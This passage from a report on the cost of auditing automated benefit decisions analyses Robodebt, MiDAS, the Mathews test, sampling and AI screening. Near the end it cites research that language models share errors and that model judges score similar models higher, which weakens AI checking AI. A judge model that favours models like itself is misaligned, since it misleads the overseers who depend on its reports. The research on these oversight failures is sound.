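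Suppose 1,000 of the invented agency's 5,000 yearly errors occur because the software counts a single back payment of wages as regular monthly income. If reviewers read every file and catch 80% of the errors, they correct 800 of these cases, miss 200, and have to repeat the work the next year. If one reviewer notices the pattern and a programmer corrects the rule, that prevents all 1,000 errors every year from then on. This is why the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues for weighing the cost of finding such a fault against all the cases it affects.

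Systematic errors can also be concentrated in one group even when the average error rate is low. If only 2,000 of the agency's claimants received back payments, half of the decisions about them would be wrong, while the agency's overall error rate remained 5%. Robodebt similarly harmed people with irregular work the most, and someone with a steady wage all year might never have noticed a problem.

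Appeals are a poor remedy for this kind of error, because each one corrects a single decision and can leave the rule in place. Australian tribunals ruled against averaging in at least 424 cases, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government usually neither challenged these rulings nor changed the rule. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) notes that rulings from the first tier of the tribunal were not public. When a claimant won there, other people with the same problem had no easy way to find out.

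### Which checks could have found the faults

Nobody can rerun these schemes with better auditing, so what follows is inference. The costs are rough and use the invented agency's rate of $60 per reviewer hour.

In Michigan, a small random sample would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, recommend that agencies regularly check random samples of AI outputs. Auditors need large samples to measure rare errors, but most of MiDAS's findings were wrong. With a true error rate of 85%, a sample of 50 cases would usually give an estimate between 75% and 95%. Checking those cases would have cost about $12,000, even at four hours per case, including calls to claimants and employers.

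If the agency had done this in the first two months and stopped the automatic decisions, it could have avoided about 31,000 of the 34,000 wrongful findings that the computer made alone, assuming they were spread evenly over the 22 months. Having staff review all 40,195 cases for an hour each would have cost $2.4 million, much less than the refunds and settlements, but staff would probably have missed many of the errors.

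The appeals should also have alerted the agency. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, were settled on appeal, and that the state's auditor found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Like the overturn rates of online platforms, this figure couldn't establish the overall error rate, but it was more than enough reason to pay for a review of a sample of cases.

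Robodebt's main fault was legal, and the cheapest check, legal review, had found it before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Even if a final legal opinion had taken 200 hours, it would have cost $12,000 at the reviewer's rate, or several times that at a lawyer's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching such legal advice to proposals, which costs almost nothing.

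The tribunals provided the next opportunity to catch the error. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), a former manager of the department's appeals branch says its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 6,500 hours a year, the work of four to five full-time staff, and cost $390,000. The branch had other work, but this was about 1% of its capacity. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave detailed reasons why the debts were unlawful. If the government had acted on that decision at once, it would have ended the scheme 32 months earlier.

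However, more checking would not necessarily have helped. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice, that averaging was not permissible. The scheme continued for more than a year. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In a case like Robodebt, such a body might help mainly by publishing a warning the department preferred to ignore.

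In the Netherlands, an auditor could have read the list of data the algorithm used before its launch in 2013 and asked why nationality was on it. The auditor could also have compared how often the algorithm singled out different groups, using little more than the authority's own records. At a guess, the two checks would have taken 200 hours and cost $12,000. They could have exposed the discrimination, but finding the authority's harsh treatment of parents with incomplete paperwork would have required reading files and talking to parents. Spending two hours on each of 30,000 cases would have cost $3.6 million, a tiny fraction of the promised compensation.

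### Why scandals are limited evidence

These three cases are famous because they went badly wrong. They show how much harm uncaught errors can do, but not how often an audit prevents such harm. The public would read about the same three scandals whether three systems in ten failed this badly or three in a thousand, but auditing every system would prevent far more harm per audit if the rate were three in ten. An audit that stops a faulty system before launch may never make the news.

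Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Officials receive complaints and cautious legal advice about many programmes, including sound ones. Following up every warning would cost much more than following up the few that later proved right. This barely excuses Robodebt after 2017, when the warnings were specific and repeated, but it affects the estimated cost of catching the next such fault.

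Without automation, people would have made errors too. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of the refusals in the US food-aid programme SNAP in 2022 involved a wrong decision by a human or a failure to give proper notice. Human investigators might also have harmed some of the people whom MiDAS wrongly accused, though probably fewer, because a caseworker can't accuse tens of thousands of people in two years.

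Researchers would have better evidence if agencies introduced the same audit at different times, in random order. They could then compare error rates and later compensation between agencies that already had the audit and agencies still waiting for it. But failures as large as Robodebt are probably too rare for a study of a few dozen agencies to measure how well audits prevent them.

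## When a review is worth its cost

Each extra check of an agency's decisions would catch a few more errors, but at some point another check costs more than the errors it prevents would. Lawyers and economists argued about where that point lies long before agencies used AI, mostly in disputes over whether someone should get a hearing.

### The economic rule

Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, divides the costs of settling legal disputes into two kinds. Error costs are society's losses when a court reaches the wrong result. Direct costs, or procedure costs, are mainly the time of judges, lawyers, witnesses and the parties themselves. A good procedure keeps the sum as low as possible:

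total cost = error cost + procedure cost

Spending another dollar on procedure is worthwhile only if it lowers the cost of errors by more than a dollar. Otherwise, society is better off tolerating the errors.

Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the rule to government agencies as well as courts. Suppose an agency wants to deport someone or revoke their licence, and that person asks for a hearing like a trial. Posner would multiply the chance of an error without a hearing by the harm the error would do, then repeat the calculation with a hearing. The difference is what the hearing is worth, and the agency should hold one if it costs less than that. Lawyers had usually debated such cases by appealing to intuitions about fairness or asking whether the sanction formally counted as a penalty. Posner conceded that his estimates would rarely be better than crude approximations.

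Delay affects both the cost of errors and the cost of running the courts. Evidence gets worse with time, so waiting leads to more errors, but a court that never kept anyone waiting would need many more judges. Posner therefore objected only to excessive delay, while most experts on the courts treated all delay as an evil.

The rule rests on two assumptions: that people can, at least in principle, put a price on the consequences of an error, and that a dollar counts the same whoever loses it. Posner writes that in ordinary civil cases the law treats a dollar that someone wrongly has to pay like a dollar of compensation that someone wrongly fails to get. Criminal law deliberately treats the two kinds of error differently. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so most mistaken verdicts favour the defendant.

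### Which decisions the agency should review

The invented benefits agency would spend $3.0 million a year to review all 100,000 of its AI decisions. Its reviewers would correct 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, saving $400 per error, or $1.6 million in total. Reviewing nothing would be better than reviewing everything. If the agency reviewed only the riskiest tenth, it would spend $300,000 to save $640,000.

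The same comparison works for a single decision. A review costs C. It prevents a loss of E if the decision is wrong, which has probability p, and if the reviewer then corrects it, which has probability d. The review is worth its cost if p × d × E is greater than C, or in other words if:

p > C ÷ (d × E)

For the agency, this threshold is 30 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or 9.4%. The 20% error rate in the riskiest tenth of cases is well above the threshold, while the 3.3% rate in the other 90,000 cases is well below it.

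So far C includes only the cost of the reviewer's time. If each review also makes the claimant wait two days, and each day of waiting costs $5, C rises from $30 to $40 per case and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

Reviewers also sometimes reverse correct decisions, which the example has ignored until now. Suppose they do this to 1% of the correct decisions they see, and each false overturn costs $400, like any other error. If W is the cost of waiting, f the rate of false overturns and F the cost of each one, a review is worthwhile when:

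p > (C + W + f × F) ÷ (d × E + f × F)

This comes to 44 ÷ 324, or 13.6%. The term f × F also appears in the denominator because a reviewer can falsely overturn only a correct decision, so this risk falls as errors become more common.

| Costs included | Threshold | Reviewing the riskiest tenth | Reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 9.4% | gains $340,000 | loses $1.4 million |
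| Also two days' delay | 12.5% | gains $240,000 | loses $2.4 million |
| Also false overturns | 13.6% | gains $208,000 | loses $2.78 million |

False overturns do much more damage when the agency reviews every decision. Its reviewers then see 95,000 correct decisions and wrongly reverse 950 of them, compared with 80 when they review only the riskiest tenth.

The agency could do still better by splitting the riskiest tenth in half. Suppose 30% of decisions are wrong in the riskier 5,000 cases and 10% in the other 5,000, which gives the same 2,000 errors. With all three costs included, reviewing the riskier half gains $266,000 and reviewing the other half loses $58,000. The agency should stop reviewing where the chance of error falls to the threshold, even if the group's average is above it.

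All of this depends on how well the agency can rank its cases by risk. If the ranking were worthless, the tenth ranked riskiest would contain only 500 errors, and reviewing it would lose $278,000. The agency could test the ranking by carefully checking 300 cases from that tenth, which would easily be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 20%. Even at twice the usual price per case, the check would cost only $18,000.

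The detection rate matters just as much. Online workers who checked emissions reports caught only 31% of mistakes about the rules. If the agency's reviewers did no better, the threshold would be 24%, counting only the cost of review, and even the riskiest tenth would not be worth reviewing. In that case the agency should find better reviewers or better software before it pays for more reviews.

A higher error cost has the opposite effect. On review cost alone, reviewing every case is worthwhile once an error costs more than $750, which is $3.0 million divided by 4,000 corrected errors. But reviewing the 90,000 less risky cases costs $2.7 million and corrects 2,400 errors, so those reviews are worthwhile only if an error costs more than $1,125. If an error costs between $750 and $1,125, the agency gains more by reviewing only the riskiest tenth. False accusations of fraud may well cost more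 than either amount, as the refunds and settlements of about $1,200 per person in Michigan suggest.

### The legal test

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats benefits that someone already receives as property. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge*, judges have used a test much like the economic rule to decide how much procedure is due. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints the Court's opinion.

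Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 he told the state agency monitoring his condition that it had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote that his disability seemed to have ended and that he could send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped after July.

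Eldridge could have asked for a reconsideration and then for a hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying. Two lower courts agreed, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court had required a hearing before the government ended welfare payments. The Supreme Court reversed their decision by six votes to two.

According to the majority, judges should generally consider three factors:

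- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure wrongly takes it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that extra safeguards would require

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need. A disabled worker might have savings, a spouse's earnings or other public aid, and would receive full back pay if the claim succeeded. The Court admitted that the hardship could still be significant, since more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing.

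The Court thought a hearing would prevent few errors, because these decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports, and claimants could already see their files and answer in writing. In weighing the government's burden, the Court counted both the cost of extra hearings and the benefits that ineligible people would receive in the meantime. If payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one. Since welfare budgets are limited, those payments might leave less for deserving claimants.

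The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. According to the Social Security Administration's text of the opinion, the figures ranged from a reversal rate of 58.6% for appealed reconsideration decisions to one of 3.3% overall. Under the economic rule, this difference could decide the case. If a hearing prevents a wrongful loss in 3.3% of cases, the loss has to be about 30 times the cost per case to justify the hearing. At 58.6%, a loss of less than twice the cost is enough. The Court did not choose between the figures and called them relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean that the first decision had been careless.

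The factors match the agency's formula fairly closely. The private interest is roughly the error cost E, the risk of error and the value of safeguards together are p × d, and the government's burden is C. Citron points out in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that Posner later described the test as minimising the sum of error costs and the costs of procedure.

Posner's rule gives equal weight to every dollar, but the Court gave more weight to a loss when the person affected was poor, which was its main reason for treating welfare differently. The Court also did not settle on a figure for the cost of the hearings. It received widely varying estimates and said only that the burden would not be insubstantial.

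Judges also use the test for a narrower purpose, to decide the minimum that the Constitution requires, and the Court told them to give substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who run the programme. An agency that wins in court may therefore still conduct too few reviews by the economic rule, and Congress can require more.

### A fixed cost and many decisions

Citron objects that the *Mathews* test works badly for automated decisions. Suppose a claimant wants an expert to examine the software that stopped her benefits, because the official at her hearing tends to trust the computer. The court will probably refuse, since it weighs the full cost of the expert against one person's benefits. But if the expert finds a faulty rule, programmers can correct it once and help every later claimant at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at a single case leaves out most of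 that gain.

In older disputes, every hearing cost money, whereas a program doesn't have to be corrected again for each case. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine students facing temporary suspension from school wanted full hearings. As Citron describes the case, nine hearings would have been cheap, but the Supreme Court refused to require them because schools would have had to hold one for every future suspension.

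The invented agency pays $54,750 to review a sample of 1,825 decisions. Suppose the errors in the sample point to a few faulty rules, and repairing them costs $200,000 and halves the number of errors. This lowers the chance of an error in each decision by 2.5 percentage points, which saves an average of $10 per decision. Over a year's 100,000 decisions, the repair saves $1 million, so the agency recovers the $254,750 it spent on the review and repair in about three months. If careful reading made the sample four times as expensive, this would take about five months.

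The problem lies more in how judges apply the test than in the test itself. The *Mathews* opinion states that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not rare exceptions. Judges who count the cost of future hearings, as in *Goss*, can also count future benefits. Citron similarly proposes comparing the fixed cost with the errors avoided in all later cases, after discounting future benefits to their present value.

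The $1 million figure applies only if the agency reviews no decisions. If it already reviews the riskiest tenth, it corrects 1,600 errors without the repair, so the repair saves only $680,000 a year. The repair can also make those reviews not worth their cost. If it halves errors evenly across all decisions, only 10% of the riskiest decisions are still wrong, which is below the 13.6% threshold. The agency would then save $116,000 a year by stopping the reviews, at least until a new sample showed that errors had risen again.

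How long the savings last depends on the software. Citron wrote mostly about systems in which programmers had translated legal rules into code. A corrected rule in such a system stays correct until someone changes the code or the law. But in a system that learns from data, an old fault may return when developers retrain it.

### What the sum leaves out

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976, the year of the decision. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) cite his argument that the case law focuses too narrowly on accuracy, although due process also concerns dignity, transparency and social trust. A claimant may want to know why the agency refused her and to answer its reasons, even if her answer is unlikely to change the result, but the economic rule counts a hearing that changes nothing only as a cost.

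A defender of the rule can reply that the agency should also count the value of being heard. With all three costs counted, reviewing the 90,000 less risky decisions loses about $3.0 million, or $33 per claimant. If being heard is worth more than $33 to each of them, the agency should review these decisions. But claimants aren't heard when a caseworker only reads their files, so the agency would have to pay for conversations as well. The reply also won't satisfy people who believe the government owes everyone an answer whatever it costs.

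Equal treatment is harder to include in this calculation. Suppose benefits depend on past earnings, and 10% of the agency's refusals are wrong for both high and low earners. A wrong refusal costs a high earner $900 and a low earner $300. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, a review saves an average of $72 for a high earner and $24 for a low earner. At $30 per review, the agency would check only the high earners' refusals, even though losing $300 may be worse for someone with no savings than losing $900 is for a high earner.

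The agency could give more weight to low earners' losses, much as the Supreme Court took need into account. If each of their dollars counted double, a review would be worth $48 and the agency would check their refusals too. But somebody has to choose the weight, and Posner thought it arbitrary to compare what money means to different people.

Some differences between claimants can be counted without special weights. Suppose one error in five leads to an eviction and costs $1,600, while the others cost $100 each. The average is still $400. But if the agency counts only the cost of review, checking a case is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.3% for a claimant who could lose a home, and above 37.5% for the rest. The agency should therefore rank cases by expected loss, not just by the chance of an error, although it may not know which claimants are close to eviction.

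The total cost is also the same whether 1,000 errors fall on people at random or on the same minority year after year. A government that objects to the second outcome can limit how much error rates differ between groups and accept a higher total cost.

People also notice some errors more readily than others. Citron gives the example of the US "No Fly" list. Officials might well study the failure if a terrorist got past its matching software, but they probably wouldn't if the software flagged a four-year-old as a possible terrorist. An agency that records only the errors it worries about will underestimate p for all the others.

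Even losses of money can be hard to value. When the agency wrongly refuses a benefit, taxpayers keep the money that the claimant loses. Posner recognised this problem in laws meant to compensate people. Somebody has to decide how much a dollar of missing compensation counts against a dollar of resources used up, and the two need not count equally.

Suppose $300 of the agency's $400 error cost is money that claimants should have received. Based on review cost alone, the threshold is 9.4% if the agency counts that money in full, 15% if it counts half, and 37.5% if it counts none. At 37.5%, no review of the riskiest tenth is worth its cost. Counting none would be odd for an agency whose purpose is to pay people what they are entitled to, but the economic rule doesn't determine how much the agency should count.

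Some losses have no agreed monetary value, such as the suicides of people whom the Australian government pursued under Robodebt. One response is to give everyone certain rights regardless of the cost-benefit calculation. Martin and colleagues discuss one such right, to opt out of AI in benefit decisions. But if it covered even software that checks forms for blank entries, and many people used it, an agency would have to run two systems, which could make everyone wait longer.

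Martin and colleagues draw on *Mathews* to argue that safeguards should match the risk. They criticise a 2023 proposal by the White House's budget office that would have required the same minimum safeguards, including an impact assessment and public consultation, for any AI that meaningfully influenced benefit decisions. Public consultation would make sense for software that decides claims alone but would be harder to justify for software that turns scanned letters into text. The final version, in March 2024, defined the affected systems more clearly and moderated the requirements, but still divided systems only into those that need the safeguards and those that don't.

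### Evaluation as a form of due process

Ho and colleagues, much the same group of Stanford researchers, go further and argue that evaluating an AI system should itself count as part of due process. Under *Mathews*, judges have to consider the risk of a wrongful loss. Neither a judge nor an agency can assess that risk properly if the agency has never measured its system's error rate. The researchers conclude that adopting AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it is probably unconstitutional.

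An agency may not know how often its model is wrong. During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency worked with Google on a model that decided which held-up claims could safely be approved and which needed a person to review them. The model helped clear a backlog of 770,000 claims. Ho and colleagues report that its projected error rate varied from 5.5% to 26.8% between weeks and that the agency had tested accuracy only before the launch, though an official later said that the model "made no mistakes". With the invented agency's costs, reviewing the model's approvals would have been wasteful in the week with the lowest error rate and clearly worthwhile in the week with the highest.

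It is also unclear whether the model did worse than people. By a federal measure, about 29–33% of unemployment decisions had faults, but these included procedural faults such as poor explanations, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

Ho and colleagues think lawsuits are a poor substitute for evaluation. In the federal case over Michigan's MiDAS software, the judges would not let the claimants sue as a class because their situations differed too much, so only four people remained in the case. In 2023 an appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune from their claims. The court relied largely on the notices and the chances to appeal, and said little about how the agency had designed and supervised the software. Michigan's state courts did find a violation of the state constitution, but these cases have not created a general duty to evaluate such systems, so the Stanford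 group's position is a proposal for how courts should read the law.

Their main evidence that evaluation is practical comes from the phone line that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, introduced in 1974. In 1978 a congressional committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether callers got through and received correct answers. A small first test found that the IRS answered about 96% of calls, after a minute on average, and that about 87% of its answers were correct. When staff referred harder questions to a specialist, only 79% of the answers were correct.

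The GAO repeated the tests over the following decade. The IRS often criticised the GAO's methods. In 1988 it set up its own system of test calls, which the GAO found reliable a year later. The IRS still uses this system and reported an accuracy of 90.4% for 2023. Nobody regularly tests the phone lines of state unemployment agencies in this way. When independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person.

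In 1989 the IRS also tried an "expert system" that suggested questions for staff to ask callers. Early results indicated a 21% improvement in accuracy, but the GAO objected that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House's budget office then refused to fund the experiment further without more testing. If the system did work, the delay meant that callers got more wrong answers, so evaluation can cause harmful delay like any other check.

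The phone line is good evidence that a large agency can keep testing its answers for decades. It is weaker evidence that testing improves them, because accuracy rose by only about three percentage points in 45 years, and the questions and sampling methods changed during that time. Test callers know the correct answer before they ring, whereas an evaluator checking an unemployment decision may have to find out why somebody left a job.

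Ho and colleagues consider two objections to a duty to evaluate, mainly where that duty would rest on the federal law against arbitrary agency decisions. The first is that demanding proof only from AI would favour the existing human system, which is often untested and may be worse. Missouri's food-aid agency, for instance, had so few staff that applicants could hardly get the interviews they needed, and a court ordered the agency to report on its progress. Ho and colleagues reply that an agency without figures on how its human staff perform could start measuring this when it introduces the AI.

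The second objection is that agencies might give up useful software to avoid the paperwork. Ho and colleagues would exempt small pilots that have safeguards, and let the depth of an evaluation depend on the risk. An agency could use anything from a simple accuracy test to a randomised trial, and would rely more on monitoring after the launch than on tests before it. Relying on monitoring is sensible because laboratory tests can miss the questions real claimants ask. But letting the depth vary leaves agencies and judges to argue about how much evaluation is enough. The invented agency could easily justify a basic evaluation, since its sample costs less than 2% as much as reviewing every decision.

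Evaluation also can't replace a chance to respond. A system might be right 99% of the time and still refuse a claimant because her former employer reported the wrong date. The system's overall accuracy doesn't help her. She needs to know why she was refused and to have someone look at her evidence. Even Eldridge, who lost his case, had been able to see his file and respond in writing before his payments stopped.

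## Cheaper ways to audit and what they miss

The invented benefits agency gains from reviewing its riskiest decisions but loses from reviewing all of them, so it has to leave most cases unread. Auditors with limited budgets can save work by choosing cases by risk, examining a model once instead of following up its results, having software do a first reading, or leaving the audit to the organisation that uses the system and waiting for complaints. Each of these methods misses different errors.

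### Targeted and random selection

Reviewers who read the riskiest tenth of the agency's cases correct one error about every three hours, compared with one every 12.5 hours if they picked cases at random. If reviewers' time is the only cost counted, 10,000 targeted reviews gain $340,000 a year, while 10,000 random reviews lose $140,000.

Targeted review can miss new kinds of error because the agency ranks its cases by what it knows about past mistakes. Suppose employers adopt a new payslip format that the software misreads, causing 1,000 errors a year, all in cases ranked as low risk. Reviewers who check only the riskiest tenth of cases would see none of them. A random sample of 300 from the year's 100,000 decisions would contain about three of these errors on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. If reviewers overlook one in five of the errors in their sample, the chance of missing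 the fault altogether rises to 9%.

Updating the ranking doesn't necessarily help. If the developers retrain it on the errors that reviewers found, all their examples come from cases the agency already suspected, and the payslip fault goes undetected.

Targeted reviews also give a misleading error rate. One in five of the decisions that reviewers see is wrong, but quoting that figure for the whole system would make its error rate look four times as high as it is. If the error rate among reviewed cases falls, the agency may also think the system has improved when the errors have only moved to cases that aren't reviewed.

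The agency can avoid most of these problems by adding a small random sample to its targeted reviews. Reading 500 of the other 90,000 cases costs $15,000 a year and saves about $5,300 in corrected errors, for a net cost of about $9,700. The sample and the results from the riskiest tenth together estimate the overall error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, provided the readers recognise the errors. If the agency drew the 500 cases from all decisions and ignored the targeted reviews, the margin would be 1.9 points.

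A more flexible method gives risky cases a higher chance of selection than others. The auditor then weights the results to correct for this, so an error in a case that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 errors. This works only if every case has some chance of selection and the agency records those chances.

Risk rankings also determine who has to wait for a review or answer an investigator's questions. The Dutch tax authority's algorithm for targeting checks singled out people of foreign descent far more often than others. A random sample spreads that burden evenly. It is also harder to evade than a fixed threshold. If an agency never checks claims below $500, a dishonest claimant who learns this can ask for $490.

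### Audits as a deterrent

An auditor who can't check every statement has to choose which ones to check, as a lender does with its borrowers. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a situation where only the owner of some income knows how large it is, unless somebody pays to verify it. The model offers one explanation for why so many loans are simple debts with a fixed repayment.

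Suppose a shopkeeper borrows $100. The shop will have $150 at the end of a good year and $60 after a bad one, which happens one year in ten, and inspecting the books costs $10. If the lender asked for a share of the money, the shopkeeper could claim every year that the year was bad, so the lender would have to keep inspecting the books. If the shopkeeper instead owes a fixed $110, the lender can accept full payment without inspecting anything. The lender inspects the books only when the shopkeeper claims to be unable to pay, and then takes whatever money the shop has, up to the full debt. The shopkeeper gains nothing by lying, and the lender spends an average of $1 a year on inspections instead of up to $10.

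The practical lesson is to check the statements that somebody would profit from making falsely. A benefits agency has more reason to verify a claimant's report that her income fell than a report that it rose. But in Townsend's model the borrower knows the truth and an inspection always reveals it. Neither assumption fits honest mistakes by an AI system. The system may misread a payslip without anyone knowing, and a reviewer who looks at the case may miss the error.

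In later models, the lender inspects only a random sample of the suspicious reports. The share it must inspect to deter lying depends on the penalty. If a lie brings in $1,000 when it succeeds and costs $9,000 when it fails, lying pays unless the chance of a check is above 10%. With a penalty of only $1,000, the chance has to be above 50%. An agency can therefore audit less by threatening higher penalties, but wrongly accused people then lose more, as they did in Michigan.

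The best-known test of audits as a deterrent is a randomised experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, reported in Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The experiment raised the share of projects that the government audited from 4% to 100%. It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. Engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken counted the difference between their estimates and the villages' officially reported spending as missing money.

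The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that this was more than enough to make them cost-effective. On a hypothetical $10,000 road, the reduction would be worth about $800, so an audit costing less than that would save public money overall. The gain to society is harder to estimate, because stolen money still benefits the thief, while a road with too little gravel is a loss to everyone who uses it.

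Olken also tested the cheaper method of involving more villagers in monitoring the projects. On average this had little effect. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers know whether they were paid but can't easily tell how much gravel is under a road. Job applicants have a similar problem with automated hiring tools, since they rarely see how a tool scored them or anyone else.

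The Indonesian experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed audit, so it doesn't show whether random checks on a tenth of an agency's cases would deter anyone. It also studied people, who could choose to behave differently. The threat of an audit has no effect on software, although it may persuade a vendor to test its product or a manager to stop using a bad one.

### Checking a model or judging its results

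Auditors can also save work by choosing when to look. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) analyses this choice using the example of a lender that trains a model to decide who gets credit. The lender picks the model after seeing its training data. The results then depend on the model and on circumstances the lender doesn't control, such as who applies and how the economy does. A regulator can write rules about the data, the model or the results.

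| What the rule covers | Example | Cost of checking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The lender may not use applicants' sex | Usually low | Other data, such as job history, that reveal much the same thing |
| The trained model, *f* | Losses in a simulated recession must stay below a limit | High if the auditor needs the training data and the model is complex | Circumstances that nobody simulated |
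| Results, which depend on *f* and θ | Defaults or gaps in approval rates must stay below a limit | Often low | Whether a result reflects a bad model or bad luck |

A rule based on results can punish the wrong company because of luck. Suppose a regulator punishes lenders if more than 6% of their borrowers default. A careful lender's model should produce 4% defaults, but a local factory closes and 9% default. A careless lender's model in another region should produce 8%, but an economic boom keeps defaults to 5%. The regulator would punish only the careful lender. It could have ranked the models correctly by testing both on the same simulated applicants before either lender made a loan.

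Gillis and colleagues argue that a regulator can examine a trained model's decision policy directly, which isn't possible with a human decision-maker. Nobody can fully describe in advance how a loan officer will judge next year's applicants, so the regulator has to rely on rigid rules beforehand or results afterwards. The researchers concede that a regulator short of resources may still prefer to look at results if examining models costs much more, but they show in a worked example that examining the model can be worthwhile even then. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not measure what regulators spend on either method.

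How misleading the results are depends on the training data. If past borrowers closely resemble new ones, the results mostly reflect the lender's choices, and a cheap check of results works fairly well.

A regulator can also set a rule about models but inspect them only when something goes wrong. Suppose 100 lenders each have a model, ten of the models are bad, and inspecting one costs $50,000. Inspecting them all before use costs $5 million. If the regulator waits for suspicious results, which appear at eight of the lenders with bad models and twelve of the others, it inspects only 20 models and spends $1 million. But all ten bad models operate in the meantime, and the regulator never finds two of them. The harm exceeds the $4 million saved if each bad model does more than $400,000 of harm before the regulator acts, even without counting the later harm from those two.

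Results can also be incomplete. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses reliable people can therefore have an excellent repayment record. Benefit agencies have the same problem with claimants who give up after a refusal, so an agency that audits by results also needs to fully review a sample of its refusals.

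### Letting software choose the cases

At $30 per review, the invented agency can't have people read every case, but a second AI system might screen each one for $0.50, or $50,000 for all 100,000 decisions. The agency could then send its reviewers the 10,000 decisions that the second system flags as most suspicious, instead of the riskiest tenth from its existing ranking.

The table counts only the costs of review and screening.

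| | Existing ranking | Screen that finds other errors | Screen with the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors in the 10,000 reviewed cases | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Savings from corrected errors | $640,000 | $960,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of screening | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
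| Net gain | $340,000 | $610,000 | $130,000 |

A good screen adds $270,000 a year to the agency's gain, and a poor one wastes $210,000. The price of the software matters much less than which errors it finds. Even if the poor screen were free, the agency would do better with its existing ranking. At $0.50 per case, the screen is worth using only if the cases it flags contain at least about 43% of all errors.

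A screening system misses some of the same errors as the system it checks when both learned from similar data or rely on the same wrong assumption. For example, a screen trained on Robodebt's past decisions would probably have failed to flag income averaging because it was normal in those decisions.

Overlapping errors can also make a system look more reliable. Suppose the agency has a second model decide every case and sends reviewers the cases where the two disagree. Each model is wrong in 5% of the 100,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats only 250 of the first one's 5,000 errors. The models disagree in 9,500 cases, and 4,750 of these are errors by the first model. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the models disagree in only 5,000 cases, and reviewers see 2,500 of those errors. Agreement between the models is then 95% rather than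 90.5%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

Such overlap seems common among language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, the figure would be about 33%. Models from the same developer or with the same design tended to err together more often, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when from different developers.

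*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Struber and colleagues, similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which is a particular problem when the judge is meant to check the other model's work.

Buying the screen from a different vendor may therefore help less than an agency would expect. However, these studies mostly used test questions rather than benefit claims. The agency also can't use the 60% figure in its calculation, because it measures how often models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The calculation needs the share of one model's errors that another would fail to flag.

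The agency can measure that share itself. If careful readers have already found 250 wrong decisions in a random sample, the agency can run the screen on the whole sample and count how many of those 250 it flags. If it flags 30%, the margin of error would be about six points, which is precise enough to justify rejecting the screen. The sample must be random because errors found through the existing ranking would show only whether the screen catches the errors that the ranking already catches.

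Simple checks can be a useful alternative to a second model. A program that compares reported income with payroll records, or looks for payments to people recorded as dead, will miss most subtle errors, but it doesn't depend on what either model learned. A good screen may also slightly reduce reviewers' fatigue, since 30% of the decisions they read would be wrong, compared with 20% under the existing ranking.

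### New York's hiring audits

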